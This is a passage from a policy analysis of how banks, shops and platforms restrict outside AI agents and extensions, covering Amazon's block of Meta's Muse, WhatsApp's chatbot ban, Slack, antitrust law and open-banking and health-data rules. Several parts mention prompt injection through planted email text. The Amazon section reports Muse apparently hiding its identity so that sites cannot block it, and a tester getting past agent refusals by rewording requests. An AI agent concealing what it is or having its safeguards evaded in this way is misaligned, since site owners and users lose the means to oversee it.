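The harm to ad blocking seems to have been smaller than its defenders feared. Karlo Lukic and Lazaros Papadopoulos of Goethe University Frankfurt compared ad blockers built for the two versions in 2025 and found no statistically significant loss of effectiveness. Their result doesn't cover users who depended on special filters, or tricks that advertisers haven't tried yet. Both sides were partly right. Google had a convincing security reason to ban downloaded code, but a much weaker one to remove a blocking function while still letting extensions watch traffic.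 Because it introduced both changes under one name, it could easily defend the second with arguments for the first.

### Websites that have no say

A Chrome extension with access to all websites can read a customer's balance on her bank's page. Google has reviewed the extension and she has agreed to install it, but nobody has asked the bank. If the extension steals her money, the bank may have to investigate a transfer that came from her own browser.

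The bank can't do much about a customer's extensions. Some leave traces that a website can detect, as Hsu and colleagues note, but websites can use the same traces to track people. *Towards Browser Controls to Protect Cookies from Malicious Extensions* (2024) proposes a more limited defense. A website stores a small file called a cookie in a customer's browser to keep her logged in, and an extension that copies it may be able to enter her account. Under the proposal, a website could mark a cookie so that the browser would block extensions from accessing it. The bank could then protect her login without deciding which extensions she may use.

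This lack of a veto has also done a lot of good. Few newspapers would approve an ad blocker, and a shop might not approve an extension that looks for lower prices elsewhere. Password managers and tools for disabled readers work on millions of websites because their developers don't have to negotiate with each one. OAuth does give the data holder a veto. Google can use it to protect Gmail users from a careless app, but it can also block some kinds of app entirely.

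Browser agents such as Comet are closer to extensions, but Amazon would like to treat them more like OAuth apps. Under the extension model, the gatekeeper is the browser maker, which may have an agent of its own. Google, for example, offers Gemini in Chrome and also reviews the extensions that let rival agents work there. A browser maker that refuses an agent can keep it away from most of the web, not just from one shop's customers.

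### What carries over to agents

Banks and mail services could follow Google in applying stricter checks to software that can do more. Google asks little of an app with narrow access, more of one that reads mail, and most of one that moves the mail through a server. A bank could let any registered agent read a balance, require a modest test before small payments, and require a full laboratory assessment only for large transfers. It should base the thresholds on an agent's total activity, because developers of harmful extensions learned to keep them just below the level that attracted attention. Google wrote its Gmail policy for outside developers, but a bank that must not discriminate would have to apply its tests to its own assistant too.

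Gmail's exemption for personal use would also work for self-run agents at a bank, with a cap on payments. The bank would have to watch for a company that distributed one agent to thousands of people and told each one to register it as their own.

Annual review is too slow for agents. If a provider makes a harmful change at a random time between annual reviews, the change will be in use for an average of six months before the next review. Automatic updates caused the same problem in the Chrome Web Store. A bank should test an agent after each significant change. It should also be ready to cancel the agent's client ID within minutes and to warn other data holders, because they would still be giving the agent access.

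The best rule in Manifest V3, that an extension must contain all of its code, has no real equivalent for agents. The rule lets a reviewer read everything an extension will ever run. An agent's provider can keep the program and the model from changing, but it can't control what arrives in the woman's inbox, and every email is in effect a chance for a stranger to supply new code. A data holder therefore can't rely on approval as heavily as a store does. It has to put more effort into limits that still hold after an approved agent has gone wrong, such as a mail tool that can only write drafts or a payment permission that works for one bill.

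## Telling a security reason from a commercial one

A bank that won't let an outside agent pay bills may be protecting its customers, its own AI assistant, or both. Mixed motives are probably more common than outright pretext. The bank's security staff may worry about stolen money while its product managers worry about a rival assistant, and the chief executive may approve a block that satisfies both groups.

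It is therefore hard to say which motive was the real one, and more useful to ask whether the data holder would impose the restriction for security alone. Suppose a shop expects an agent to cause $30,000 a year in fraud, and expects to lose $50,000 in profit from customers who leave if it blocks the agent. The shop would admit the agent if it considered only these two amounts. But if blocking the agent also preserves $100,000 in advertising income, the shop gains $80,000 by refusing, and the advertising is the deciding reason even though the fraud is real. If the expected fraud were $70,000, the shop would block the agent even without the advertising, and the extra income would be no reason to object to the restriction.

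### Signs of a pretext

Outsiders rarely see a data holder's internal figures, so they have to judge its reasons by its behavior, starting with how it treats its own agent. If a bank requires outside agents to pass a test for prompt injection but has never given the test to its own assistant, it probably isn't relying on the test for safety. This comparison can mislead, because an assistant that keeps data on the bank's own servers may be less risky. A data holder with no agent of its own may still be favoring a partner's.

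Another sign of a commercial reason is that the holder ignores a milder limit that would deal with its stated worry. A fear of stolen payments is a reason to cap payments or have the customer confirm them, but it doesn't explain why an agent can't read a balance. However, milder limits cost money to build and are hard to apply when the agent works through a browser.

A holder should also have some evidence about the agent it refuses. If it has none, its worry may apply equally to the agents it admits. But a new agent has no record, and a bank that published everything it knew about a weakness might help attackers. Evidence can also be selective, since a holder that investigates only its competitors' agents will find faults only in those.

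A holder that cares about a fault should be willing to say what would fix it, and to reconsider once the provider does it. A holder that sets a new condition as soon as the provider meets the last one may have a commercial motive. But some faults cannot be fully fixed. No provider can promise that its agent will resist every planted instruction, and a bank may reasonably distrust a provider that broke its last promise.

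If a holder calls an agent dangerous and then admits it for a share of the agent's sales, the danger was probably not the main problem, since a fee alone doesn't make an agent safer. A fee can still be consistent with a security concern if it pays for monitoring or insurance, or comes with a contract requiring audits. An outsider would need to compare the fee with the cost of those protections.

Finally, an outsider can ask whether the block would make sense if it excluded no rival. Antitrust lawyers call a version of this the "no economic sense" test. It catches a company that gives up money only to hurt a competitor, but it misses other commercial motives. For example, a shop might block an agent made by a company it doesn't compete with, because agents don't look at ads. The test also clears a restriction that has a small real benefit but does great harm.

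The best evidence is often in a company's internal messages. In January 2013 Twitter launched Vine, an app for short videos that let new users find their Facebook friends. That day a Facebook executive proposed cutting off Vine's access to friend lists, and Mark Zuckerberg answered, "Yup, go for it." Nobody in the published messages mentions a danger to users. Facebook later defended its policy of restricting apps that copied its main functions, calling it common in the industry, so the rule was openly commercial rather than a pretext. But the public learned of the exchange only in December 2018, when a committee of the British Parliament published it after Twitter had already shut Vine down.

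### Proportional restriction

Pattison and colleagues propose a test that doesn't depend on motives, borrowed from constitutional law, where courts use it to decide whether a government may limit a right. A restriction on agents must be well suited to its stated aim. It must also be necessary, meaning that no milder restriction would achieve that aim, and its costs must not outweigh its benefits.

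The aim must also concern a concrete risk, so the holder needs evidence about the kind of agent it is restricting. This evidence can come from incidents, audits or attacks that testers have carried out, so a bank need not wait for a customer to lose money. Pattison and colleagues would not accept a "what if" scenario without evidence, or a wish to keep customers' data locked in, as a reason for a restriction. They would accept restrictions aimed at particular unlawful acts, such as insider trading, and, in exceptional cases, restrictions that keep agents out of support groups and other forums meant for people.

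Suppose the woman's bank blocks every outside agent from her account because planted text might cause one to send money to a thief. The block is suited to preventing such thefts, but it isn't necessary if having her confirm each payment in the bank's app would work as well. Whether it would depends on how the bank defines its aim. Confirmation may be enough to keep losses low, but only a complete ban will ensure that no agent ever causes a loss. Weighing the ban's benefits against its drawbacks is meant to prevent a bank from justifying a ban by defining its aim so strictly. This requires someone to decide how much the woman's saved time is worth against a small chance of theft.

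An honest but overcautious bank can fail the proportionality test, and a bank that mainly wants to hurt a competitor can pass it if the agent is dangerous enough. The test is therefore a good way to decide which restrictions should survive, but not which companies deserve punishment.

### Amazon and Muse

Amazon cited concerns about security, privacy and transparency when it blocked Meta's agent Muse in September 2026, Bishop (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*. Its most convincing complaint is that Muse doesn't identify itself, which Amazon's terms require agents to do with a short text in each request, according to Deutscher (2026) in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse agent from shopping on users’ behalf*. Amazon also objects that Muse can open a customer's account pages and purchase history at the customer's request. Constantin reports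 that Amazon accuses Muse of scraping account data and Meta of never telling it that Muse would enter the store.

Meta responds that it designed Muse to be safe. Meta (2026) explains that each user's Muse runs on its own virtual machine, a separate computer simulated in Meta's cloud, and asks the user before it buys anything. A second agent, Sentinel, runs on the same machine and controls Muse's access to the internet. When Muse proposes an action, Sentinel allows it, blocks it or asks the user, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Meta can still use the queries users send to its models unless the users opt out. It plans a version in which only the user holds the key to her data.

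Amazon can't check most of this from outside, and it can't tell which visitors are Muse if Muse doesn't identify itself. In *Population Two Arrives*, Gosschalk describes asking Muse why it doesn't, and one of its answers was that websites would probably block it. Gosschalk, whose company sells defenses against bots, warns that a model's explanation is only plausible text and doesn't reveal what Meta's engineers decided. Still, the risk of being blocked is a real incentive not to identify an agent. He also got past some refusals by Muse or Instinct, a similar agent, by repeatedly rewording his request. That gives a shop some reason not to rely entirely on safeguards inside the agent, although he doesn't publish the details and Amazon's reported objections don't mention any customer who lost money.

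Amazon's case looks weaker when its own agents are considered. Alexa for Shopping, which Amazon introduced in May 2026, answers questions typed into the store's search bar by default, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026). Genasci Smith and colleagues note that it draws on a customer's full shopping history, and that customers don't learn how it weighs their interests against Amazon's profits or its advertisers. Amazon can fairly reply that it already has this history, whereas Muse takes some of it to another company. That supports limits on what Muse may copy, but it doesn't explain why Muse can't look up a product's price.

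Amazon also has an agent, Buy for Me, that does to other shops roughly what Muse does to Amazon. It buys goods from other companies' websites for customers who stay in the Amazon app. In January 2026 some independent retailers complained that Amazon had listed their products without asking. Amazon answered that any business could opt out. That answer is consistent with its demand that Meta respect a shop's decision to stay out, but hard to reconcile with its complaint that Meta never announced Muse's arrival.

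Meta also probably could not end the block by fixing the fault. Amazon asked Meta to remove the store from Muse, not just to make Muse identify itself. PPC Land reports that Amazon had changed its robots.txt file in August 2025 to keep out bots from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Those bots were easier to refuse than Muse because they gave their names. The comparison is imperfect, since some of them probably collected pages for purposes other than shopping. Still, Meta has little reason to identify Muse if doing so would probably make the block more reliable.

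Amazon has a large commercial motive for blocking agents. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent, and plans to block Google* (2026) reports that it earned $68 billion from advertising in the previous year, about a tenth of its revenue. Perplexity says Amazon's real reason is to protect that income, because agents, in a phrase quoted by RetailWire, "don't have eyeballs" for ads. Amazon has blocked dozens of agents, not only those of its closest competitors. This suggests that it isn't singling out Meta, but a company protecting its ads would also block agents broadly. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October 2025 that the company was talking with possible agent partners, so it doesn't reject outside agents in principle. If it later admits an agent for a share of sales without requiring new security measures, its case against Muse will look much weaker.

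For now Amazon has a sound reason to refuse an agent that hides what it is. On security grounds alone, though, it should be willing to admit Muse if Meta makes it identify itself. Amazon could let Muse search and compare products, keep it away from account pages, and ask the customer to confirm each purchase in Amazon's own app. If Amazon still blocked Muse after Meta had agreed to all this, its reason would have to be something other than security.

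### Chatbots on WhatsApp

Meta is on the other side of the argument at WhatsApp. Businesses connect their systems to the messaging service through a programming interface. AI companies could use it too, which let people message ChatGPT or smaller assistants such as Luzia like any other contact. On October 15, 2025, Meta announced a ban on general-purpose assistants using the interface. The ban took effect on January 15, 2026, leaving only Meta's own assistant, Meta AI.

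Meta gave a technical reason rather than citing theft, saying that chatbots strained systems it had built for businesses to serve their customers. That could well be true, since people may send an assistant far more messages than they would send an airline. But Meta could have limited the number of messages or charged for the extra load. The ban also covered any company whose main product was a general-purpose assistant, however little strain that assistant caused, while an airline could go on using AI to answer its customers.

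Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the ban in December 2025 while it investigated whether Meta was abusing a dominant position. Brazil's authority, CADE, issued a similar order in January 2026 and rejected Meta's appeal in March. The European Commission began its own investigation in December 2025 and later extended it to Italy (PPC Land, 2026).

On March 4 Meta let the assistants back in for a fee. This weakened its technical objection, because charging chatbots doesn't reduce the strain they put on a system unless the fee pays for more capacity or reduces the traffic. The Commission concluded that the fee was in practice equivalent to the ban. Teresa Ribera, the commissioner in charge of competition, called it too high for competitors to sustain, although Chan (2026), in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, notes that she gave no details.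 At a hypothetical price of 5 cents a reply, an assistant's provider would pay $30 a month for a person who received 20 replies a day, and many people use such assistants free of charge.

On June 9 the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access to WhatsApp within five working days, on the terms that applied before October 15. The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) describes the order as temporary and based on a finding that Meta's conduct breaks competition law "at first sight". It will last until the investigation ends or June 2029, whichever comes first. In *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026), Ribera says that Meta gave "no convincing justification" for its changes. The full decision also rejects Meta's argument that technical pressures justified the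 exclusion, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

Meta said it would appeal. It objects that OpenAI and other very large companies will now use for free a product that ordinary European businesses pay for. This is a reasonable complaint about the remedy, but it concerns money and doesn't support a complete ban. A fee that reflected the real cost of carrying the messages, and that Meta AI also had to cover in its own accounts, would address the worry about strain without favoring anyone.

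The three authorities have acted on early evidence, and their interim orders do not settle whether Meta broke the law. Still, most of the signs suggest a commercial reason for the ban. Meta exempted its own assistant, skipped milder limits, excluded a whole category of competitors and dropped the ban when it could charge. The security case was also unusually weak, because an assistant on WhatsApp receives only the messages that people send to it.

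### AI search in Slack

Slack, a workplace messaging service owned by Salesforce, had a better reason for its restrictions. In May 2025 it changed its terms to bar outside software from exporting customers' messages in bulk, keeping long-term copies of them or using them to train large AI models. This hurt companies such as Glean, whose AI search copies a business's documents and messages into an index that software can search quickly. Glean told customers that the change would make it harder for them to use their own data with the AI service they had chosen.

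Slack also slowed down many commercial apps that hadn't gone through its marketplace. A new app of this kind could make one request a minute for a channel's history and receive at most 15 messages each time. At that rate, copying ten million messages would take about 463 days. Software that a customer built for its own use could still make at least 50 requests a minute and receive up to 1,000 messages each time, enough to copy the same messages in under three and a half hours.

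Salesforce said it was strengthening the safeguards on how outside apps store, use and share data. Copies do create a real risk. If an employee deletes a message or loses access to a channel, the copy in an outside index may survive, and a thief who breaks into the index can read messages from many companies at once. The woman with the electricity bill may not be able to judge such a risk, but Glean's customers are businesses with their own security staff. They can inspect a supplier and hold it to a contract, so Slack has a weaker case for overruling them than a bank has for overruling her.

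Slack did offer a milder alternative, a Real-Time Search interface that lets approved outside software send a query and receive matching messages without keeping a copy of everything. Slack says its own search tool also doesn't store what it finds when it searches other companies' services, which suggests a consistent view about copying. But Slack still has a complete index of the messages on its service. A competitor that must get its results from Slack's search engine can't rank them by its own methods, and may give worse answers when a question also concerns documents stored elsewhere.

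Security could therefore justify the rules about storage, at least for customers who want them. The ban on indexes is harder to defend when a customer has checked its supplier and accepts the risk. Salesforce sells AI search and agents that compete with Glean's, so it benefits when only its own tools can search a business's messages well. As with Google's Manifest V3, outsiders have to judge the sensible protection separately from the restriction that weakens competing products.

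### Why US antitrust law seldom compels access

A refused agent provider would find it hard to win a case under US antitrust law. Section 2 of the Sherman Act prohibits a company from monopolizing a market or trying to, so the provider must first show that the data holder has monopoly power or a dangerous probability of getting it. Few individual banks or shops have either, and even a monopolist can usually choose whom it deals with.

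In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court explained why courts are wary of forcing companies to share with competitors. A telecommunications law required Verizon to share its local telephone network with competitors, and a customer of one competitor sued, alleging that Verizon had deliberately filled competitors' orders badly. The court held that the alleged conduct did not violate the Sherman Act. It feared that forced sharing would discourage investment and leave judges to set prices and terms. It also warned that mistaken rulings could deter honest competition.

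*Aspen Skiing v. Aspen Highlands* (1985) is the main exception. One company owned three of the four ski mountains in Aspen, Colorado, and had long sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. It ended the arrangement and refused to sell its competitor lift tickets even at full retail price. The court upheld a verdict against the company because it had given up sales and customers' goodwill without a convincing business reason, apparently to hurt its smaller competitor. The court later said in *Trinko* that this case was near the outer limit of liability.

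Meta's ban on chatbots in WhatsApp resembles *Aspen* in that Meta ended an arrangement that had already worked. But Meta could reply that it had carried the chatbots' messages for free and so gave up no profit by stopping. Amazon, by contrast, never had an arrangement with Muse. The Commission's order against Meta rests on European law, under which a dominant company is more likely to be liable for closing a system it had opened to others.

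In 2021, in a case brought by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US judge considered Facebook's treatment of apps such as Vine. He ruled that a general policy of refusing to deal with competitors was not unlawful. He left open whether a particular refusal might have been, but the ones at issue dated from 2013, too long ago for the order the FTC wanted. A commercial motive doesn't by itself make a refusal illegal in the United States, so a company can often admit the motive and still win. It therefore has less reason to invent a security excuse for the courts than for its customers.

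*United States v. Microsoft* (2001) is somewhat more favorable to agent providers, because Microsoft had used the design of its product against a competitor. It had made its browser hard to remove from Windows, which discouraged computer makers from installing another. The appeals court asked whether this harmed competition and then whether Microsoft had a good technical reason. Microsoft had none for some of the design choices, and the court held it liable. Pattison and colleagues suggest that a platform might similarly break the law if it redesigned its interface to shut out other companies' agents without any benefit to users. They compare this with a medical company that altered its biopsy gun so that competitors' needles no longer fit. A platform that can show even a modest security benefit would be much harder to challenge.

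### Blocks that customers don't know about

Consumer protection law could apply without proof of a monopoly. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits deceptive and unfair practices. A company's statement or omission is deceptive if it would probably mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to her choices. Pattison and colleagues argue that this definition could cover a site that sells subscriptions as full access while secretly slowing or blocking customers' agents. The argument gets stronger as more people choose services partly based on whether their agents can use them.

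A deception claim over Amazon's popup would be weak, because Amazon told customers plainly that they couldn't use Muse. The claim would be stronger against a shop that showed an agent false prices or endless loading pages. A false explanation might also be deceptive. If a bank told customers that an agent had failed a security test it had never run, they might give up a product they would otherwise have kept.

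A practice is unfair if it causes consumers substantial harm that they can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. A secret block is hard to avoid, because the user may think her agent works badly. But Pattison and colleagues don't think the FTC should call a restriction unfair if security, fraud or privacy concerns justify it, so the agency would still have to decide whether they do.

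The FTC has not yet shown how it will treat such cases. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that its actions against AI companies have mostly concerned exaggerated advertising, though in recent years it has used its power over unfair practices more widely, including against manipulative website design. The agency also can't easily create a general right of access by rule, because appeals courts have recently struck down several of its major rules. It is more likely to act against one company that misled its customers than to tell every company which agents to admit.

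### Can outsiders judge a security reason?

Data holders can object that judges and officials are bad at telling security reasons from commercial ones. When a precaution prevents an attack, a judge who sees no attack may conclude that the precaution was unnecessary. The best evidence may also be secret. If banks are fined for wrongly refusing an agent, but wrongly admitting one leads only to losses for some customers, they will admit agents they consider dangerous.

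A regulator that judges most cases correctly can still punish many honest data holders. Suppose that 80 of 100 blocks are made for real security reasons and 20 use security as a pretext, and that the regulator wrongly condemns 10 percent of the honest blocks and catches 70 percent of the pretexts. It would condemn 8 honest holders and 14 dishonest ones. More than a third of those condemned would have done nothing wrong, even though the regulator judged 86 of the 100 cases correctly.

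This is a good reason to keep penalties mild, but not to abandon review. An order to narrow a block, or to reconsider an agent after its provider has fixed it, harms an honest holder much less than a large fine. A regulator could reserve fines for holders that ignore such orders or lie about their reasons. It could also let a holder suspend an agent immediately on reasonable suspicion, and ask for evidence only if the suspension lasts more than a few days. The holder could submit sensitive evidence in confidence, and the regulator should judge the decision by what the holder knew at the time.

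Much of the review requires no security expertise. An official can find out whether a bank gave its own assistant the same test, whether it told the provider what was wrong, and whether it dropped its objection when the provider offered to pay. Courts can also handle some technical disputes. In the *Microsoft* case, the judges accepted that Windows sometimes had technical reasons to override a user's choice of browser, because the government had not rebutted Microsoft's explanation. They examined each design choice separately and did not treat Microsoft's commercial motive as proof that every technical reason was false.

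Mistakes also do less harm when an order restores something that already worked. The Commission told Meta to go back to terms under which it had carried chatbots' messages for some time, so Meta had experience of the risks. A court that ordered a bank to let outside agents send money for the first time would have no such experience to rely on, so it would have more reason to start by allowing only small payments and see what happens.

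## Banks and health records: a duty to share with a right to refuse

An official who reviews a bank's decision to block an AI agent needs a rule to judge it by. Lawmakers have already written rules for banking and health care that make a data holder share a customer's records with software the customer chooses, unless the holder has a good enough security reason to refuse. They wrote these rules with budgeting apps and hospital systems in mind, but AI agents raise much the same problem. A court stopped the American banking rule before any bank had to comply with it. European banks have had a similar duty since 2018, and American hospitals since 2021.

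### What American banks were to share

Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, entitles consumers to electronic information about their accounts. In October 2024 the CFPB issued a detailed rule to implement it. Congressional Research Service's *Access to Consumer Financial Data* (2025) explains that the rule covered banks with at least $850 million in assets and some other companies. They would have to give a customer's transactions from the past 24 months to her or to any third party she authorized. The third party could use the data only as reasonably needed to provide the service she requested.

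The data also included balances, upcoming bills, and the account and routing numbers needed to start a payment. Banks had to provide all this free of charge through an interface for outside software.

The rule would not have required a bank to let the woman's agent pay her electricity bill. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Open Banking Regulation in 2026* (2026) notes that it covered the information needed to start a payment but left the payment itself to other rules. A bank would have had to share her account number, which a payment company could use to collect the money, but it would not have had to offer agents a command for making payments. The rule would therefore probably have allowed JPMorgan and the other banks to bar agents from moving money, as they did in October 2026, provided they kept sharing the data.

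### A specific risk, applied consistently

The security exception in CFPB's *§ 1033.321 Interface access* lets a bank deny access when granting it would conflict with policies reasonably designed to meet its legal duties on financial soundness, information security or risk management. But the denial must also be reasonable, meaning that it is "directly related to a specific risk of which the data provider is aware" and that the bank applies it consistently and without discrimination.

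Three things count in a bank's favor when it refuses access, though none is decisive: the bank followed an industry standard on risk, it used standard criteria that it shows to any third party on request, or the third party lacks a certificate from a body that the CFPB recognizes.

A bank may refuse a third party solely for presenting no evidence of adequate security. It may also refuse one solely for not publishing its legal name, website, security contact, and identifier from a global register of legal entities. A company can easily meet the second requirement, but a person who runs her own agent has no company to register.

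The rule splits the burden of proof. The agent provider must first say who it is and offer some evidence that it protects data. If the bank still wants to refuse, it must identify a specific risk, but it doesn't have to wait for a theft. If it had hijacked the agent in its own test, it could cite the result, and would then have to refuse other agents that did equally badly. Its case would be weaker if it knew only that planted text can hijack agents, since that is true of every agent it admits.

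However, the consistency requirement concerns how the bank applies its denials, and the bank's own assistant never has to request access from outside. A provider might therefore struggle to use the requirement to make the bank put its assistant through the same test. A full nondiscrimination duty would have to cover that assistant expressly.

### Why a court stopped the rule

A Kentucky bank and two banking associations sued on the day the CFPB finalized the rule. After the change of administration, the CFPB agreed that its rule was unlawful, and an association of financial technology companies took over the defense. On October 29, 2025, the court barred the CFPB from enforcing the rule. According to Orrick's *District court halts CFPB from enforcing Section 1033 rule* (2025), the compliance dates are on hold until the agency finishes reconsidering the rule.

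The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Kentucky's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) bears directly on AI agents because it interprets who counts as a consumer under Dodd-Frank. Under the statute, the term covers not only the person herself but also anyone who acts for her as an "agent, trustee, or representative". Agents and trustees, in the legal sense, owe a duty of loyalty to the people they act for. The judge concluded that "representative" probably has a similar meaning, so Congress had not given ordinary commercial apps a right to the data.

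He also found that the CFPB had probably failed to consider how four features of the rule would together affect security. Banks had to share payment details, were responsible for checking third parties, and could refuse access only on narrow grounds. The rule also didn't prohibit screen scraping, in which software logs in with a customer's password and copies what it finds. The association replied that the CFPB had dealt with each feature, and that grouping them didn't create a new legal defect.

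The ruling was preliminary and concerned what the banks were likely to prove. It faulted the CFPB's reasoning but did not reject a specific-risk test. A regulator could keep the test if it explained why banks would be safe sharing payment details under it, or if it removed those details from what banks must share.

The rule has not been repealed. Consumer Finance Monitor notes that the injunction binds only the CFPB, so state officials might argue that they can enforce the rule themselves. New York legislators introduced a bill in March 2026 that would also forbid fees and allow denials only for a specific, known risk, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The bill was still in committee in June. A federal proposal, the GUARD Financial Data Act, would go further in one respect by barring banks from refusing data companies that log in with a customer's password, unless the customer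 has opted out.

### Who may act for the customer

In August 2025 the CFPB reopened the main disputes. Its *Personal Financial Data Rights Reconsideration* (2025) asks who counts as a representative, whether banks may charge, and whether the rule protects security and privacy well enough. It also asks who is best placed to judge whether a third party meets security standards.

The banks want a narrow definition. The Consumer Bankers Association (2025) argues that apps and data aggregators, the companies that carry data between banks and apps, do business with the customer and often make money from her data, so they don't act on her behalf as a trustee does. It adds that she can already download her records and give them to anyone. If the CFPB disagrees, the association wants third parties to accept liability for misused data and hold enough capital to pay for it. It also wants a ban on screen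 scraping, and objects to sharing payment details because thieves could use stolen account numbers to take money.

The aggregators answer that the customer's informed consent should determine who represents her. FDATA (2025), their trade association, argues that Congress writes "legal representative" or "fiduciary" when it means someone with a duty of loyalty, and did so elsewhere in the same act. A right that only the customer could use would add little to what she can already do on her bank's website. FDATA accepts that third parties should meet security standards, but it wants independent certification to replace each bank's own review, partly to stop banks from using "security" as a pretext.

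Both sides have a point. The banks are right that consent doesn't make a company loyal, and an agent provider may earn commissions from the shops it recommends. But a duty of loyalty isn't a security measure, because a loyal agent can still follow instructions in a stranger's email. The capital and liability requirements the banks want would address the risk more directly, and they would work under either definition.

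In *On Reconsideration*, Morrison Foerster expects the definition to matter a great deal for payments by agents. Calling software an agent doesn't make its provider an agent in law. A provider that promised in its contract to put the user's interests first would have a better claim to be a representative, even on the banks' reading. An agent that the customer runs herself might avoid the question, because she is the one asking for the data. But the bank could then satisfy the statute by giving her a file to download, which would let an agent sort last month's spending but not pay a bill today.

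### What a bank may charge

Without waiting for the new rule, JPMorgan told aggregators in 2025 that it would start charging for data, with the highest fees for companies that focus on payments. In September it reached an agreement with Plaid, a large aggregator, that included undisclosed prices. PYMNTS's *Jamie Dimon Slams the Door on Rogue AI Agents* (2026) reports that, by the bank's count, only 13 percent of data requests came from customers making transactions. Much of the rest presumably came from apps that refresh their data in the background.

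Answering data requests does cost banks money, but that doesn't explain why payment companies should pay the most. The Congressional Research Service notes that banks earn fees when customers pay by card, and that the reported prices may be meant to discourage payments made directly from bank accounts. A fee based on the number of requests would be easier to defend.

The CFPB reportedly plans to let banks charge third parties that exceed a set number of free requests. Such a rule would affect agents more than older apps. Suppose a bank allowed 100 free requests per customer each month and charged one cent for each additional request. An app that checked the balance once a day would incur no charge. An agent that checked every hour to warn the woman before a bill bounced would make 720 requests in a 30-day month, and its provider would owe $6.20. The provider could reduce the cost by having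 the agent check less often, but the bank's own assistant would incur no charge unless the rule required the bank to count the assistant's requests too.

The CFPB has moved slowly. In January 2026 it dropped its plan for a quick interim rule and chose full notice-and-comment rulemaking, according to CU Times' *CFPB Shifts to Full Rulemaking for Section 1033 Rewrite* (2026). In August it sent a proposal to the White House for review without releasing the text, Consumer Finance Monitor reports, and the text still appears to be unpublished. *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* (Berry, 2026) reports that experts expect either the banks or the technology companies to sue, depending on how the rule handles fees.

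Many banks share data under private contracts. American Banker's *On the day of a would-be deadline, open banking is in flux* attributes this to customer demand and the banks' wish to end less secure ways of collecting data. These contracts can cover liability and audits in more detail than the rule did. But a large bank can impose terms on a small agent provider, and the customer has no say in them.

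### How European banks have to admit payment companies

Under the European Union's second Payment Services Directive, a customer with an online account may use an outside company to read her account or start a payment from it. Her bank cannot require the company to sign a contract with the bank. The bank must also treat payment orders sent through the company like orders from the customer herself, including in timing and charges, unless it has an objective reason to treat them differently.

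In exchange, the outside company has to satisfy a regulator before it can operate. A company that starts payments needs a license, initial capital of at least €50,000, and insurance or a similar guarantee. One that only reads accounts needs registration and insurance. Each identifies itself to banks with a digital certificate that lists its authorization number, permitted role and regulator. The bank checks the certificate automatically, so it doesn't have to investigate the company.

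Like a signed web request, the certificate identifies a company, not its software. The European rules deal with this partly by limiting what the software can do alone. The bank normally has to authenticate the customer for each electronic payment, using a code that works only for one amount and one recipient. If planted text made the woman's agent try to send her electricity money to a thief, she would usually have a chance to notice the wrong name. Some payments are exempt, such as small ones and those to recipients she has marked as trusted, so an attacker might still succeed.

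Because of these protections, the bank has only a narrow right to refuse. Under article 68, it may deny a company access for "objectively justified and duly evidenced reasons" relating to unauthorized or fraudulent access by that company. The bank must tell the customer why, if possible in advance, unless doing so would compromise security or break another law. It must also report the case immediately to its regulator, which assesses it and can take action. The bank must restore access when the reason no longer applies.

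The bank therefore needs evidence about this company's conduct. If nobody had yet misused an account, a laboratory test in which the agent obeyed planted instructions probably wouldn't be enough, though it might well have been under the American rule. The European bank could report its worry to the regulator or stop a suspicious payment, but it would generally have to keep the company connected.

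### Obstruction without refusal

European banks have found other ways to discourage outside companies. Even before the directive, German banks' standard terms forbade customers to enter their security codes on other companies' payment sites. The banks cited security, but in 2016 Germany's competition authority found that the terms illegally hindered competitors and were not a necessary part of a consistent security plan.

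After the directive gave those competitors a right of access, some banks made access inconvenient. In June 2020 the European Banking Authority, which coordinates the EU's national bank regulators, published an opinion on such obstacles, which included making customers type in their account numbers by hand, asking them to confirm their consent again, and requiring outside companies to register separately with the bank. In February 2021 the Authority told national regulators to act against banks that had not removed the obstacles. The European Commission still found problems with the quality of banks' interfaces when it reviewed the directive in 2023.

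Some extra steps are justified because they prevent fraud. But if a customer can pay in the bank's own app after confirming once, the bank needs a reason to make her confirm three times when she pays through another company. People use agents to save time, so a bank could admit every agent and still make them all useless by adding unnecessary steps.

The successor to these rules, the Payment Services Regulation, tries to close this loophole. The Commission proposed it in 2023, and the European Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement in November 2025. The proposal lists prohibited obstacles, including many of those above. It also requires a dedicated interface for outside companies and a dashboard where customers can see and withdraw the permissions they have given. It keeps a security exception much like the one in article 68. After years of experience, the Commission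 evidently thought the right to refuse was less of a problem than the obstacles banks could create without refusing access.

### Health records

In American health care, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 prohibits "information blocking", which covers practices likely to interfere with the access, exchange or use of electronic health information. The ban applies to doctors and hospitals, companies that make certified record systems, and networks that exchange records. The Department of Health and Human Services has defined exceptions, and the rules took effect in April 2021. There is no license for the outside software.

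The security exception is worded more strictly than the rules in the other two systems. A restriction must be directly related to protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of health information. It must be "tailored to the specific security risk being addressed", and the holder must apply it consistently and without discrimination. If the holder is following a security policy, the policy must be in writing, respond to risks the holder has assessed, and agree with recognized standards. Without such a policy, the holder must have decided from the facts of the case that the restriction was necessary and that no reasonable alternative would interfere less with access.

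This is close to the proportionality test that Pattison and colleagues propose for agents. A hospital couldn't refuse an agent simply because the danger was real. It would also have to consider whether it could give the agent fewer records or a slower connection.

To use the exception, the holder must show that it met every condition. Failing to do so doesn't automatically make it guilty, because the enforcer must also show what the holder knew. Doctors and hospitals violate the ban only if they know that a practice is unreasonable, while a company that makes record systems is liable even if it only should have known that the practice would interfere with sharing.

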